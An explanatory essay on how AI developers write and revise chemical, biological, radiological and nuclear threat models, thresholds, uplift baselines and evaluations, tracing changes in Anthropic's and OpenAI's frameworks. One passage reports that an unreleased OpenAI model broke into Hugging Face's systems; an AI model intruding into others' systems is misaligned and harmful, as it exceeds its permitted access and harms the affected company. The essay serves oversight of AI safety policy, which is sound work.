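# How AI developers revise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models, and how to tell refinement from moving goalposts

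## From a feared misuse to a test result: how the standards are built

Before the largest AI developers release a new model, they check whether it could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. CB means chemical and biological only. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a model must have. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

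These documents change often. Anthropic (2026) put version 3.4 of its policy into effect in July 2026, the ninth version since September 2023. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework that summer, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and handles legal duties, such as those under California's AI transparency law SB 53, in separate documents. A company that writes its own standard, runs the tests and announces the verdict can improve the standard as it learns, but it can also bend the standard to suit itself. To tell which has happened, readers first need to know how the parts of the standard fit together.

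### Why developers test for this, and why only indirectly

Biology and chemistry are dual-use, meaning that the ability that helps a researcher plan an experiment can also help an attacker plan an attack. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* concedes that terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare, with limited casualties. The company still treats even a modest increase in the risk as a high priority because the worst outcome could be so severe. It argues that pathogens have caused some of the most damaging catastrophes in history, defences are hard to build, and an attack might come without warning.

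Some evidence also comes from actual use. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven areas of harm. According to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company described five cases of dual-use research and banned accounts. Such cases are hard to interpret because dual-use research often has an innocent purpose.

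No developer can test directly whether its model would help a terrorist, because that would require making a weapon and real attackers would not take part. Anthropic therefore tests tasks that require similar skills, but admits that the results are hard to translate into real danger. It does not know how skilled an attacker would be, and experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how needed to apply theory. Nuclear weapons development is harder still to study because much of the necessary expertise is secret. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concludes that nobody can study it fully outside a classified setting.

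### The chain, link by link

Take an invented company, Tern, which is about to release a model called Tern 4.

Tern starts with a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, with what resources, by what broad route, and what help an AI model would add. Tern's threat model concerns one person with a basic science degree, modest savings and a year to spare, who wants to make a known biological weapon. The AI model would take the place of an experienced colleague whom this person cannot ask. Real developers also need a rule for choosing which threats to model. OpenAI requires a plausible causal route to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The requirement that harm be measurable is odd,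 because a danger can be large even if it can't be measured.

Tern derives a capability threshold from the threat model, which states what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply. Tern's threshold is reached when a model "significantly helps a person with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon". Anthropic currently has two such thresholds, CB-1 for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons and CB-2 for enabling the development of novel ones. A developer could instead set a limit on the computing power used in training, or on the estimated probability of a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the main developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, explains that most of them prefer capability thresholds because computing power is a poor guide to danger and probabilities of catastrophe are very hard to estimate.

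The drawback is that the wording is vague. Developers write "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these words have no agreed definition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI's wording left open whether a model had to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

Tern next sets up proxy evaluations, which are safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. It asks biologists to write 100 questions about why a harmless laboratory procedure went wrong. It also runs an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. Volunteers in both groups plan a harmless project, and experts grade the plans. Finally, Tern pays for expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate its responses.

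Test results depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model that refuses half the questions will look less capable than it is, so OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse on safety grounds and treats even those results as a lower bound. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the RSP, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

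For each test, Tern has fixed in advance a pass mark, the score that would signal concern. On the questions it is 70 out of 100. OpenAI calls its pass marks "indicative thresholds", a term easily confused with the capability threshold. The capability threshold is a written description, and deciding whether a model meets it takes judgement. A model can score above a pass mark without meeting that description.

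Tern 4 scores 74 on the questions. In the trial it falls short of the mark, and the red-teamers find its advice useful but marred by serious mistakes. Someone must then decide whether it has crossed the line. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership has the final say. The Frontier Model Forum holds that one evaluation will rarely settle the matter, so the process relies on judgement. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and described the CB-2 verdict as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A company may also add safeguards without concluding that a model has crossed the line. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections and called the step precautionary, because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

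Under its own rule, Tern declares the threshold reached if even one result is above its pass mark. It then switches on its safeguards, which are filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. The safeguards required at this stage can also change. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its own if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than that developer.

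The last step is publication. A system card reports the tests of one new model, while Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the risk from all its models together. Tern publishes its scores and its verdict but withholds the 100 questions. Some of what a developer learns is an information hazard, which is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. OpenAI allows itself to redact for safety or to protect intellectual property, and readers may not know which reason explains a given redaction.

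### Uplift and the choice of baseline

The figure that comes closest to the question in the threat model is uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with a stated baseline. As a formula:

uplift = result with the model ÷ result without it

If Tern's volunteers average 60 points with the model and 30 without it, the uplift is 2. Tern's pass mark for the trial is 2.5. (In one real trial, Anthropic measured about 2.5 against a pass mark of 2.8.) But "without the model" can mean several things, and which one Tern chooses can determine the verdict.

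| What the comparison group may use | Score without Tern 4 | Score with Tern 4 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tools that existed in 2021 | 20 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Today's search engines, no chatbots | 30 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Today's search engines and an older chatbot | 48 | 60 | 1.25 |

Tern 4 is over the mark in the first row and under it in the other two. In the last row, no model could reach the mark, because even a perfect score of 100 would give an uplift of only about 2.1. A company that updates its baseline but not its pass mark may therefore unknowingly create a test that can never trigger an alarm.

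The Frontier Model Forum sees a case for measuring uplift against a fixed year, because this prevents what it calls a "shifting goalpost". Suppose that five successive models each raise scores by a quarter over the model before. Each looks harmless, with an uplift of 1.25 over its predecessor, but a fixed baseline would show that the fifth has an uplift of about 3 over the starting point. As time passes, however, a fixed baseline increasingly counts help that an attacker could now get elsewhere as uplift from a new model, even though withholding the model would change little. Anthropic deals with this problem in its Risk Reports by asking how much risk its own systems add to that from other developers' systems, and how much risk there would be if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does.

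A ratio can also hide people's starting level. Going from 2 points to 6 and going from 20 to 60 are both threefold uplifts, but in the first case nearly everyone still fails.

### One model, several verdicts

Tern has declared that Tern 4 reached the threshold. Without touching the model, it could reverse that verdict in at least four ways.

The developer could reword the threshold so that a model must be able to "take the place of an experienced specialist" rather than only help significantly. Tern 4 would then fall short with the same scores, because the red-teamers found mistakes that a specialist would not have made. The developer could replace the test with a harder set of questions, on which the model scores 48, well below the pass mark of 70. It could keep the old questions and raise the pass mark to 80. Or it could keep the threshold, test and pass mark but weigh the evidence differently.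 It would drop the rule that one high score is enough and give the disappointing trial more weight than the score of 74.

Each of these changes might be right. If science students without AI average 72 on the questions, a mark of 70 never meant danger, and Tern ought to raise it. If the questions mainly test memorised facts, harder ones are an improvement. But each change might equally be a way to release Tern 4 with fewer restrictions.

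Developers can also revise other parts of the chain, such as the assumed attacker and the testing schedule. If the threat model allows for three people with a laboratory, where it used to assume a single amateur, the AI model's mistakes matter less because one of the three may catch them. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Revisions that loosen a rule for a respectable reason, as this one did, are likely to be among the most common and the hardest to judge.

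### Refinement and moving the goalposts

A refinement is a revision that makes a standard track the same danger more accurately. Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as dangerous so that a model gets a different verdict, without evidence that the danger was misdescribed. The new wording or number may be the same in both cases. Raising Tern's pass mark to 80 is refinement if the reason is the students' scores, but moving the goalposts if the reason is that 74 would delay the launch. Real cases are usually harder to classify, because a company can have both good evidence for a change and a launch date to meet.

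Re-scoring, or judging the same model under both the old and the new standard, is a useful check. Tern would report that Tern 4 reached the original threshold but does not reach the revised one. Readers would then know the effect of the revision, but they would still have to judge whether it was justified. That can remain in dispute even when the new text is public. Anthropic said it revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, read the new version as a narrowing.

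A company also moves the goalposts if, with no new evidence, it lowers the test score at which it treats a model as dangerous, perhaps to look careful. Its filters then block legitimate questions from biologists. Openly applying safeguards as a precaution is different because the threshold stays the same. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having reached its High threshold for biological and chemical risk while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" of this.

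Leaving everything unchanged is also a problem, because tests become outdated. This usually happens through saturation, when leading models all score so high that a test no longer separates them. Suppose that two years later, every model Tern builds scores above 95 on the 100 questions, including a small one that gives volunteers no measurable help in a trial. Meanwhile, its largest model has learned to work from photographs of a failed experiment, which the written questions never covered. Tern could truthfully say that it had not changed its standard, but the pass mark of 70 would no longer show which models to worry about.

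## Which weapons and which attackers are counted

A threat model pairs a weapon with an attacker. A developer that drops either from its list stops testing for that danger without having to change any pass mark. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both shortened their lists of weapons and changed how they described the attackers. They gave good reasons for some of these changes and hardly any for others.

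### Radiological and nuclear weapons

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) put all four kinds of weapon in one category and rated models on it from "low" to "critical". In the April 2025 version, the category covers only biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

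OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons on a new list of Research Categories. For its Tracked Categories, which include biology and chemistry, OpenAI sets thresholds and tests major new models against them before release. For Research Categories, it works on threat models and measurement methods and periodically reviews the findings, but it sets no thresholds. If a model proved useful for nuclear or radiological weapons, OpenAI would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. It still checks that its models refuse dangerous requests about these weapons, but refusal tests don't measure how much help a model could give.

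OpenAI's main reason was the secrecy that makes nuclear weapons hard to study. It added that an attacker would face physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material and specialised equipment, which advice from a chatbot does not remove. In 2023, when all four weapons still counted, OpenAI had already singled out biology and chemistry because their material requirements "are not as onerous", and it had called its own thresholds "speculative". The argument about physical obstacles was therefore on record sixteen months before the change, which is some evidence of refinement. If the company had no good way to measure nuclear capability, its old ratings can't have meant much for nuclear weapons.

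The case for not tracking radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is weaker. The obstacles that OpenAI listed apply to building a nuclear weapon. It called radiological risks "related but distinct" and did not explain why it does not track them. It may have left them out because the framework covers only very large harms and it judged nuclear risks likely to be much more severe, but it could easily have stated that reason.

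OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, makes that explanation less likely. It sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and it names all four weapons as a risk. It sets the bar for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, down from thousands of deaths. Yet its upper risk tiers again centre on biological and chemical threats, and radiological weapons still have no tier of their own. For radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI repeated its 2025 reasons almost word for word.

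Anthropic kept all four weapon types for longer. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has thresholds for "CBRN weapons", which version 3 replaced. The first Risk Report under version 3, published in February 2026, covers four categories of catastrophic risk, two of which concern weapons: known chemical or biological weapons, and novel ones. Radiological and nuclear weapons are not on the list. Anthropic introduced the list as "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", and it reserves the word "catastrophic" for the worst harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". That definition could exclude a radiological weapon but hardly a nuclear one, so the argument for leaving out nuclear weapons would have to be that a chatbot makes little difference to who can build one.

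It is hard to say how much narrower the scope became when Anthropic dropped the R and N from "CBRN", because much of the old scope was never public. In 2025 Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It worked from an internal list of worrying CBRN capabilities, which it treated as sensitive but planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders do not know how many nuclear or radiological entries the list had, if any. Anthropic also said it would keep the list up to date, so the working scope could change between public versions of the policy.

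### Biology ahead of chemistry

Both companies kept chemical threats in their thresholds but gave them less weight than biological ones. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it would build safeguards against both but give priority to biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe. It uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category, so it could miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology. OpenAI also narrowed part of its top level, Critical. In 2023 one clause covered a model that, connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out the whole production of a "CBRN threat" without human help. By 2025 the clause covered only a "biological threat". The emphasis on biology continues in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), where the part on biological and chemical capabilities has one set of evaluations for "High biological capabilities"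 and another for "Critical biological capabilities", but no matching pair for chemistry.

Anthropic worries most about pandemics because they have historically killed many people, are hard to defend against and may come without warning. Its description of the novel-weapons threat refers to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic was already using biology as its working case well before the label changed. Its 2025 policy had a second, higher CBRN threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and Anthropic provisionally defined this threshold by what a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" could achieve. It gave no equivalent for chemists or physicists.

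It is reasonable to rank biological weapons above chemical ones, because an infectious agent, unlike a chemical one, can keep spreading after an attack, which makes the worst case much worse. That ranking justifies testing biology first and more thoroughly, but not inferring much about a model's chemistry capabilities from its biology score. A company that keeps "chemical" in the name of a threshold encourages readers to assume that someone has tested those capabilities too.

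### Anthropic's novice

Anthropic first wrote separate capability thresholds into its policy in October 2024. The next version, from March 2025, calls the novice threshold CBRN-3, and its change log lists no change to that threshold. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly assist" people with "basic STEM backgrounds" (some training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) in getting, making or using a CBRN weapon. Anthropic compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but "no initial specialized expertise".

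Each of these assumptions affects how easily a model reaches the threshold. If the novice had only a week, even an excellent model might not get anyone to a weapon, so models would almost never reach the threshold. With ten years, a determined person could learn the field without AI, and the model would add less. A year is long enough to fail and try again. Assuming that money is available leaves knowledge as the main obstacle, which makes sense because language models supply knowledge. A science graduate needs less help than someone who left school at sixteen, so a model will reach a threshold written for graduates sooner, but there are fewer graduates.

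Anthropic's baseline of "2023-level online resources" is ambiguous because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the baseline could include early chatbots or leave them out. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is "hard to make in practice" and said it specified the year to define the concept, which is risk relative to the world as it was in 2023. OpenAI's baseline, the tools available in 2021, avoids this ambiguity because it predates ChatGPT.

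The 2025 policy is also inconsistent about how much help counts. In its summary of the thresholds, a model must help people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, but the detailed version in the appendix has "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Help at a single stage is enough under the appendix wording, so a model that was useful only for production would cross the threshold there, whereas the summary requires help all the way to an attack. This is probably just loose drafting, but anyone re-scoring an old model under CBRN-3 would have to decide which wording to apply.

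CB-1, which replaced CBRN-3, still concerns attackers with basic technical training. It covers only known chemical and biological weapons, whereas CBRN-3 covered any CBRN weapon, known or novel. Novel weapons now have a separate threshold, CB-2. The 2025 policy had assumed that the attackers were funded, but in February 2026 Anthropic summarised them as "individuals or small groups with limited resources". Taken literally, the new wording would mean that fewer models meet the threshold, because attackers with less money would need more help from the model. But the wording comes from a summary table, so it is weak evidence that the threshold changed.

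Anthropic also had to decide which thieves to count, because someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's filters. It required models at CBRN-3 to be protected against theft by non-state attackers. It left defence against better-equipped thieves to a higher security standard, which it had not yet specified but expected to require for models that could help state weapons programmes. This makes some sense because a state with its own experts gains little from a model that only helps novices, but it assumes that the state will not pass the model on.

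### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's 2023 framework had a finer scale. A model was Low if it was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. It was Medium if it gave "existing experts" meaningfully better help in making a known CBRN threat. It was High if it gave such help to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" (OpenAI's example was an introductory undergraduate biology course), or if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. It was Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a *highly dangerous* novel threat, helped "anyone" make a known one, or could carry out the whole process through connected equipment.

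In April 2025 OpenAI removed its Low and Medium ratings, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is mostly fair, because under the old rules the company could release a model rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place. The threshold that triggered action was between Medium and High, and OpenAI kept it. But readers lost a public rating that showed when a model had become useful to experts.

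The changes to the two remaining levels matter more. High now means "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Naming a baseline year was an improvement, as the 2023 definition of High had none. But the 2023 definition also covered helping an expert create a novel threat of any severity, because OpenAI considered even a weak one "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". Novel threats now count only at Critical, and only if they are highly dangerous.

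The 2025 text of OpenAI's framework removed the clause about "anyone" from the definition of Critical. In 2023, a model that could guide a person with no scientific training through making a known biological weapon would have been Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the rating. Under the 2025 text the same model is High, so OpenAI may continue developing it behind strong security and may release it with sufficient safeguards. The framework's change log does not mention this change, but it does contain a principle that would explain it. High is for capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors", and Critical is for those that create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Under this principle, enabling more people to make a known weapon increases an existing risk, so no increase in their number, however large, will make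 a model Critical.

The table sets the old and new versions side by side.

| Version | Novice, known weapon | Trained expert, known weapon | Novel weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High; Critical if no training is needed | Medium | High; Critical if highly dangerous |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | No level | Critical if highly dangerous |
| OpenAI, May 2026 (legal duties) | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Tier 3 if highly dangerous |
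| Anthropic, March 2025 | CBRN-3 | CBRN-4, for state programmes | CBRN-4, for state programmes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1 | No separate threshold | CB-2 |

The middle column now has fewer entries. Both companies once had a category for trained people making known weapons, although Anthropic's covered only those in a state programme, whose existing work a model might speed up. OpenAI's legal framework includes help for this group again, but in the lowest tier, together with models that offer "minimal advantage" over a search engine.

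The surviving novice level still does not specify what share of novices a model must enable, and Anthropic's "significantly assist" has the same problem. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm supports the strict reading, because one successful attacker could be enough to kill thousands. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which raised the objection, presents the stakes as lower because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anything large happens. This is plausible for most crimes but much less reassuring for a pathogen, because the first successful attack might already be a large one.

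The legal framework makes the vague words slightly clearer. Its definition of Tier 2 matches that of High, and OpenAI illustrates it with help "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that a non-specialist could not easily find online or in manuals. Testers can look for that kind of help, but the example still leaves out how many novices must succeed.

Hacking, rather than biology, led OpenAI to begin rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the summer of 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it would "evolve" the framework and needed something broader. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems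 of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also described hacking as the cause. The 2025 levels were still in use on 17 November, when, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both High for biological and chemical capabilities.

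### Where other developers drew the lines

While OpenAI was removing types of weapons, Google DeepMind was adding them. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, covered only biological weapons, with one level for help to amateurs and another for help to experts. In February 2025 the company widened the scope to CBRN but merged the two levels into one about attackers with few resources, which left no separate level for experts.

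Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only chemical and biological weapons and was unusually explicit about the attacker's skill. It listed known medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill and, separately, high-impact biological weapons, both known and novel, in the hands of highly skilled people. Amazon's framework of the same month covered all four types of weapon, and its test was whether a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy one. "Reliably" partly specifies what share of novices must succeed, but it sets a high bar, since a model that got one amateur in fifty to a working weapon would not meet it. In August 2025, xAI instead required its models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This measure does not account for the attacker's skill or the model's underlying ability.

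### Novices or trained scientists

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the risk from experts was limited because they "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". In other words, experts would learn less from a model than other people would, and misusing it could damage their reputations.

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 is relevant to which attackers are counted. The five biological cases that FOX Business reported from it included suspected weapons-relevant research by trained scientists. If the suspicions are right, a career in science does not deter everyone from such work. It never has, but earlier threat models assumed that it did, without much evidence either way.

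Experts probably do gain less than novices from a model's help, but this matters less than it seems. Suppose (all the figures are invented) that 10,000 people with a basic science degree want to make a known weapon, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.1, and a model that triples their chances raises it to 0.3. Suppose also that 50 hostile specialists each have a 1 in 100 chance, and that the same model raises it to 1.4 in 100. Their expected number of successes rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The model adds 0.2 expected successes in each group, but an uplift trial would show a factor of 3 for novices and 1.4 for specialists, and few people would call 1.4 alarming. Thresholds that require "significant" help will therefore tend to miss the added risk from specialists.

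There was already a fair argument for paying more attention to experts, and Anthropic's own ratings supported it before the misuse report came out. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel ones, where it imagines better-resourced attackers such as expert-backed teams, "low", with substantial uncertainty. However, these ratings take safeguards into account. Anthropic had filters and other protections against the making of known weapons, but for novel weapons it listed only continued monitoring of its models' capabilities.

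Five cases are too few to justify moving attention away from novices on their own, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many accounts its investigators looked at or how they chose which cases to publish. Trained people also ask precise technical questions that an investigator can recognise as relevant to weapons, whereas a novice's clumsy question may look like curiosity or homework. Anthropic's filters are also meant to stop novices early. If the filters work, novices will be missing from a list of serious cases, and it would be a mistake to relax the filters because of that absence. Moreover, most trained scientists who ask about a dangerous pathogen are doing their job.

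It would help to know how many flagged users had scientific training, how far each had got, and whether the model gave them anything that a colleague or a library would not have. Without this information, a developer that cited the September report as a reason to loosen the novice threshold would be moving the goalposts. It would also have a commercial motive, because filters aimed at novices annoy a very large number of ordinary customers.

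A stronger reason for looking past novices is that the leading models have already reached the novice thresholds. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, and both of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models are High. A threshold that every new flagship model crosses still keeps the safeguards on, but it no longer helps anyone decide whether the next model is more dangerous than the last. Neither company's main framework now has a threshold that could help with that decision for trained people and known weapons. The 2023 definition of Medium would be a usable starting point for one if crossing it had consequences this time, such as stricter vetting of scientists who ask for exemptions from the filters.

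## How one threshold was reworded: novel weapons, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has worded CB-2, its threshold for skilled teams that make novel weapons, three ways in fourteen months. The latest wording took effect two weeks before the company released a model that came close to the threshold. Because all three texts are public, this is the clearest case for checking what a rewording does.

### From state programmes to scarce specialists

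Anthropic added the threshold as CBRN-4 in March 2025, in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model would reach it if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. Anthropic gave three examples of such uplift: designing novel weapons, "substantially accelerating existing processes", or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Any one was enough, so a model that only made a competent state programme much faster would have counted. The text set no minimum scale of harm. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), the fourth of its numbered sets of safeguards, but had not yet specified what ASL-4 would contain.

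Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) kept the same wording. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole document with version 3.0. The new version called the attackers "threat actors" and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example, so they no longer had to work for a state. A model had to "significantly help" them make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. Anthropic dropped the phrase about accelerating existing work, although speeding up an expert team is surely one way to help it significantly. It also added a requirement that the weapons have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

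The consequences of crossing the threshold changed as well. Anthropic had expected to need ASL-4 protections, but now promised protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones, extended to more uses of its models. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, counts the ASL-3 promise among the commitments that hold whatever competitors do. Anthropic kept a stricter standard, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal a model or get past its safeguards, but as a recommendation for the whole industry that it said it could not commit to following alone.

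In some respects the February rewrite, version 3.0, changed the threshold more than version 3.3 did in May, but it is harder to trace. Anthropic published redlines, which mark every change from the previous text, for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for version 3.0, presumably because nearly every line changed. Versions 3.1 and 3.2, both from April 2026, left the threshold unchanged. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May with new wording, which Anthropic kept in July in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

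### The April and May texts compared

The table compares the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) with that of version 3.3. The last column shows whether each change makes the threshold easier or harder for a model to reach.

| Condition | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Threat actors, for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "A well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Unclear |
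| Kind of help | "Significantly help" | Replace scarce expertise, so that the team need not recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Harder |
| Stages covered | Making or obtaining a weapon, and using it | The whole path from design to use | Somewhat harder |
| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Easier |
| Baseline | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier, if anything |

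Anthropic may have had the same attackers in mind both times. Millions of dollars is a lot for a terrorist cell but very little for a national weapons programme, so "moderately resourced" and "well-resourced" could describe the same team. If they don't, the richer team would need less help from the model, which would make the threshold slightly easier to reach. But the old text covered threat actors in general, while the new one describes a team that lacks a world-leading specialist and could use the model in place of one. That description doesn't fit a team that already employs such a person.

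The most important change is in the kind of help that counts. The threshold in version 3.1 depends on how much a model contributes, whereas the one in version 3.3 depends on whether the model lets a team finish something it otherwise could not finish without hiring a very rare specialist. For example, an expert team might need six years to develop a new weapon and have a one in ten chance of success. With an AI model, it might need two years and have a three in ten chance. This is significant help on any ordinary reading, so the model reaches the threshold in version 3.1 if the weapon is terrible enough. But if the team already had its specialist, the model has replaced no one and does not reach the threshold in version 3.3.

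The change in the stages matters less. Removing "obtaining" has little effect, because nobody can buy a weapon that does not exist yet. But the new phrase, "end-to-end agent design and deployment", requires the team to produce a usable weapon. Under version 3.1, the model had to help with making and using one, but the team did not have to succeed.

The new baseline is an improvement. It explicitly includes the best AI models of 2023, so it avoids the ambiguity about early chatbots in Anthropic's older novice threshold. Version 3.1 had no baseline for this threshold, so Anthropic could also have argued that a model fell short just because rival models had become equally dangerous.

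### Whether the new bar is strictly harder

Mowshowitz, the commentator who read the change as a narrowing, called the new threshold strictly harder to pass and therefore a weakening of the policy. Because of the harm condition, "strictly harder" is not literally true. If it were, every model that reached the new threshold would also have reached the old one, while some that reached the old one would miss the new.

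Two imaginary models, Alder and Birch, show how the thresholds differ. They are rated on an illustrative scale where COVID-19 counts as 1 and "far beyond" begins at 10. Alder makes expert teams much faster at developing weapons that would rate 20, but it can't replace a specialist, so it reaches only the version 3.1 threshold. Birch can replace the specialist, but only for weapons that would rate 3, so it reaches only the version 3.3 threshold. As long as a model like Birch is possible, the new threshold is not strictly harder to reach.

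A model like Birch is unlikely, though. If an AI could do the work of a world-leading weapons specialist from start to finish, it would be odd if its abilities stopped at weapons about as bad as COVID-19. Nobody could measure that limit anyway, because nobody can test how many people a nonexistent weapon would kill. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed seven evaluations relevant to novel weapons, and none of them measured the scale of harm. Anthropic judged the risk to be low because of its models' "limited capabilities", not because of the scale of the weapons they might help with.

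The harm condition had therefore probably never kept a model below the threshold, so relaxing it put little extra burden on Anthropic. Mowshowitz is right that the threshold became harder to reach in practice.

The relaxed condition still has some value because it closes a gap that seems hard to justify. Under version 3.1, a novel weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would have been excluded from the lower threshold, whose heading limits it to non-novel weapons, and would not have been destructive enough for the upper one.

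### "Clarification" and "revision"

Anthropic described the change in two ways within three days. The policy's change log said that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to track the threat model better. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". To its credit, Anthropic printed the old and new wording side by side. Mowshowitz, who learned of the new policy version from the card, accepted the word "revision" but rejected "clarification".

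Both words could be accurate, since a company can revise a text to express more exactly what it meant all along. But readers will take "clarification" to mean that no verdict changes, and Anthropic's supporting argument does not establish that. Anthropic said that the arguments in its past system cards for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model had not crossed the new one. This is probably true, but it would be equally true if Anthropic had raised the threshold. If a high-jump bar is raised from 100 to 120 centimetres, everyone who failed at 100 will also fail at 120, but an athlete who can jump 110 will now fail instead of passing. To establish that no verdict changes, Anthropic would also have to show that any model below the new threshold would have been below the old one.

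Some evidence supports Anthropic's account of what it had intended. In February, three months before the change, it compared the AI's role in this threat to "a team of world-class human experts". According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept that model below CB-2 partly because it could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to "substitute for domain expertise". Anthropic's assessors were therefore already asking whether a model could replace an expert while version 3.1 was in force, although "domain expertise" is a lower bar than world-leading expertise.

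Anthropic's April verdict that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold also left open the case that its own policy singled out. Anthropic concluded that the model gave limited uplift to attackers who could not already develop such weapons, but it was uncertain how far the model might accelerate those who could. It repeated both points in May for Opus 4.8. The only attackers that version 3.1 of the policy gave as an example were expert-backed teams, which belong to the second group.

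Version 3.3 thus changed the text to match how Anthropic was already applying it. The people doing the assessments may well have seen this as a clarification. But outsiders had only the earlier text to go by, and Anthropic's practice had been too lenient by the standard it set.

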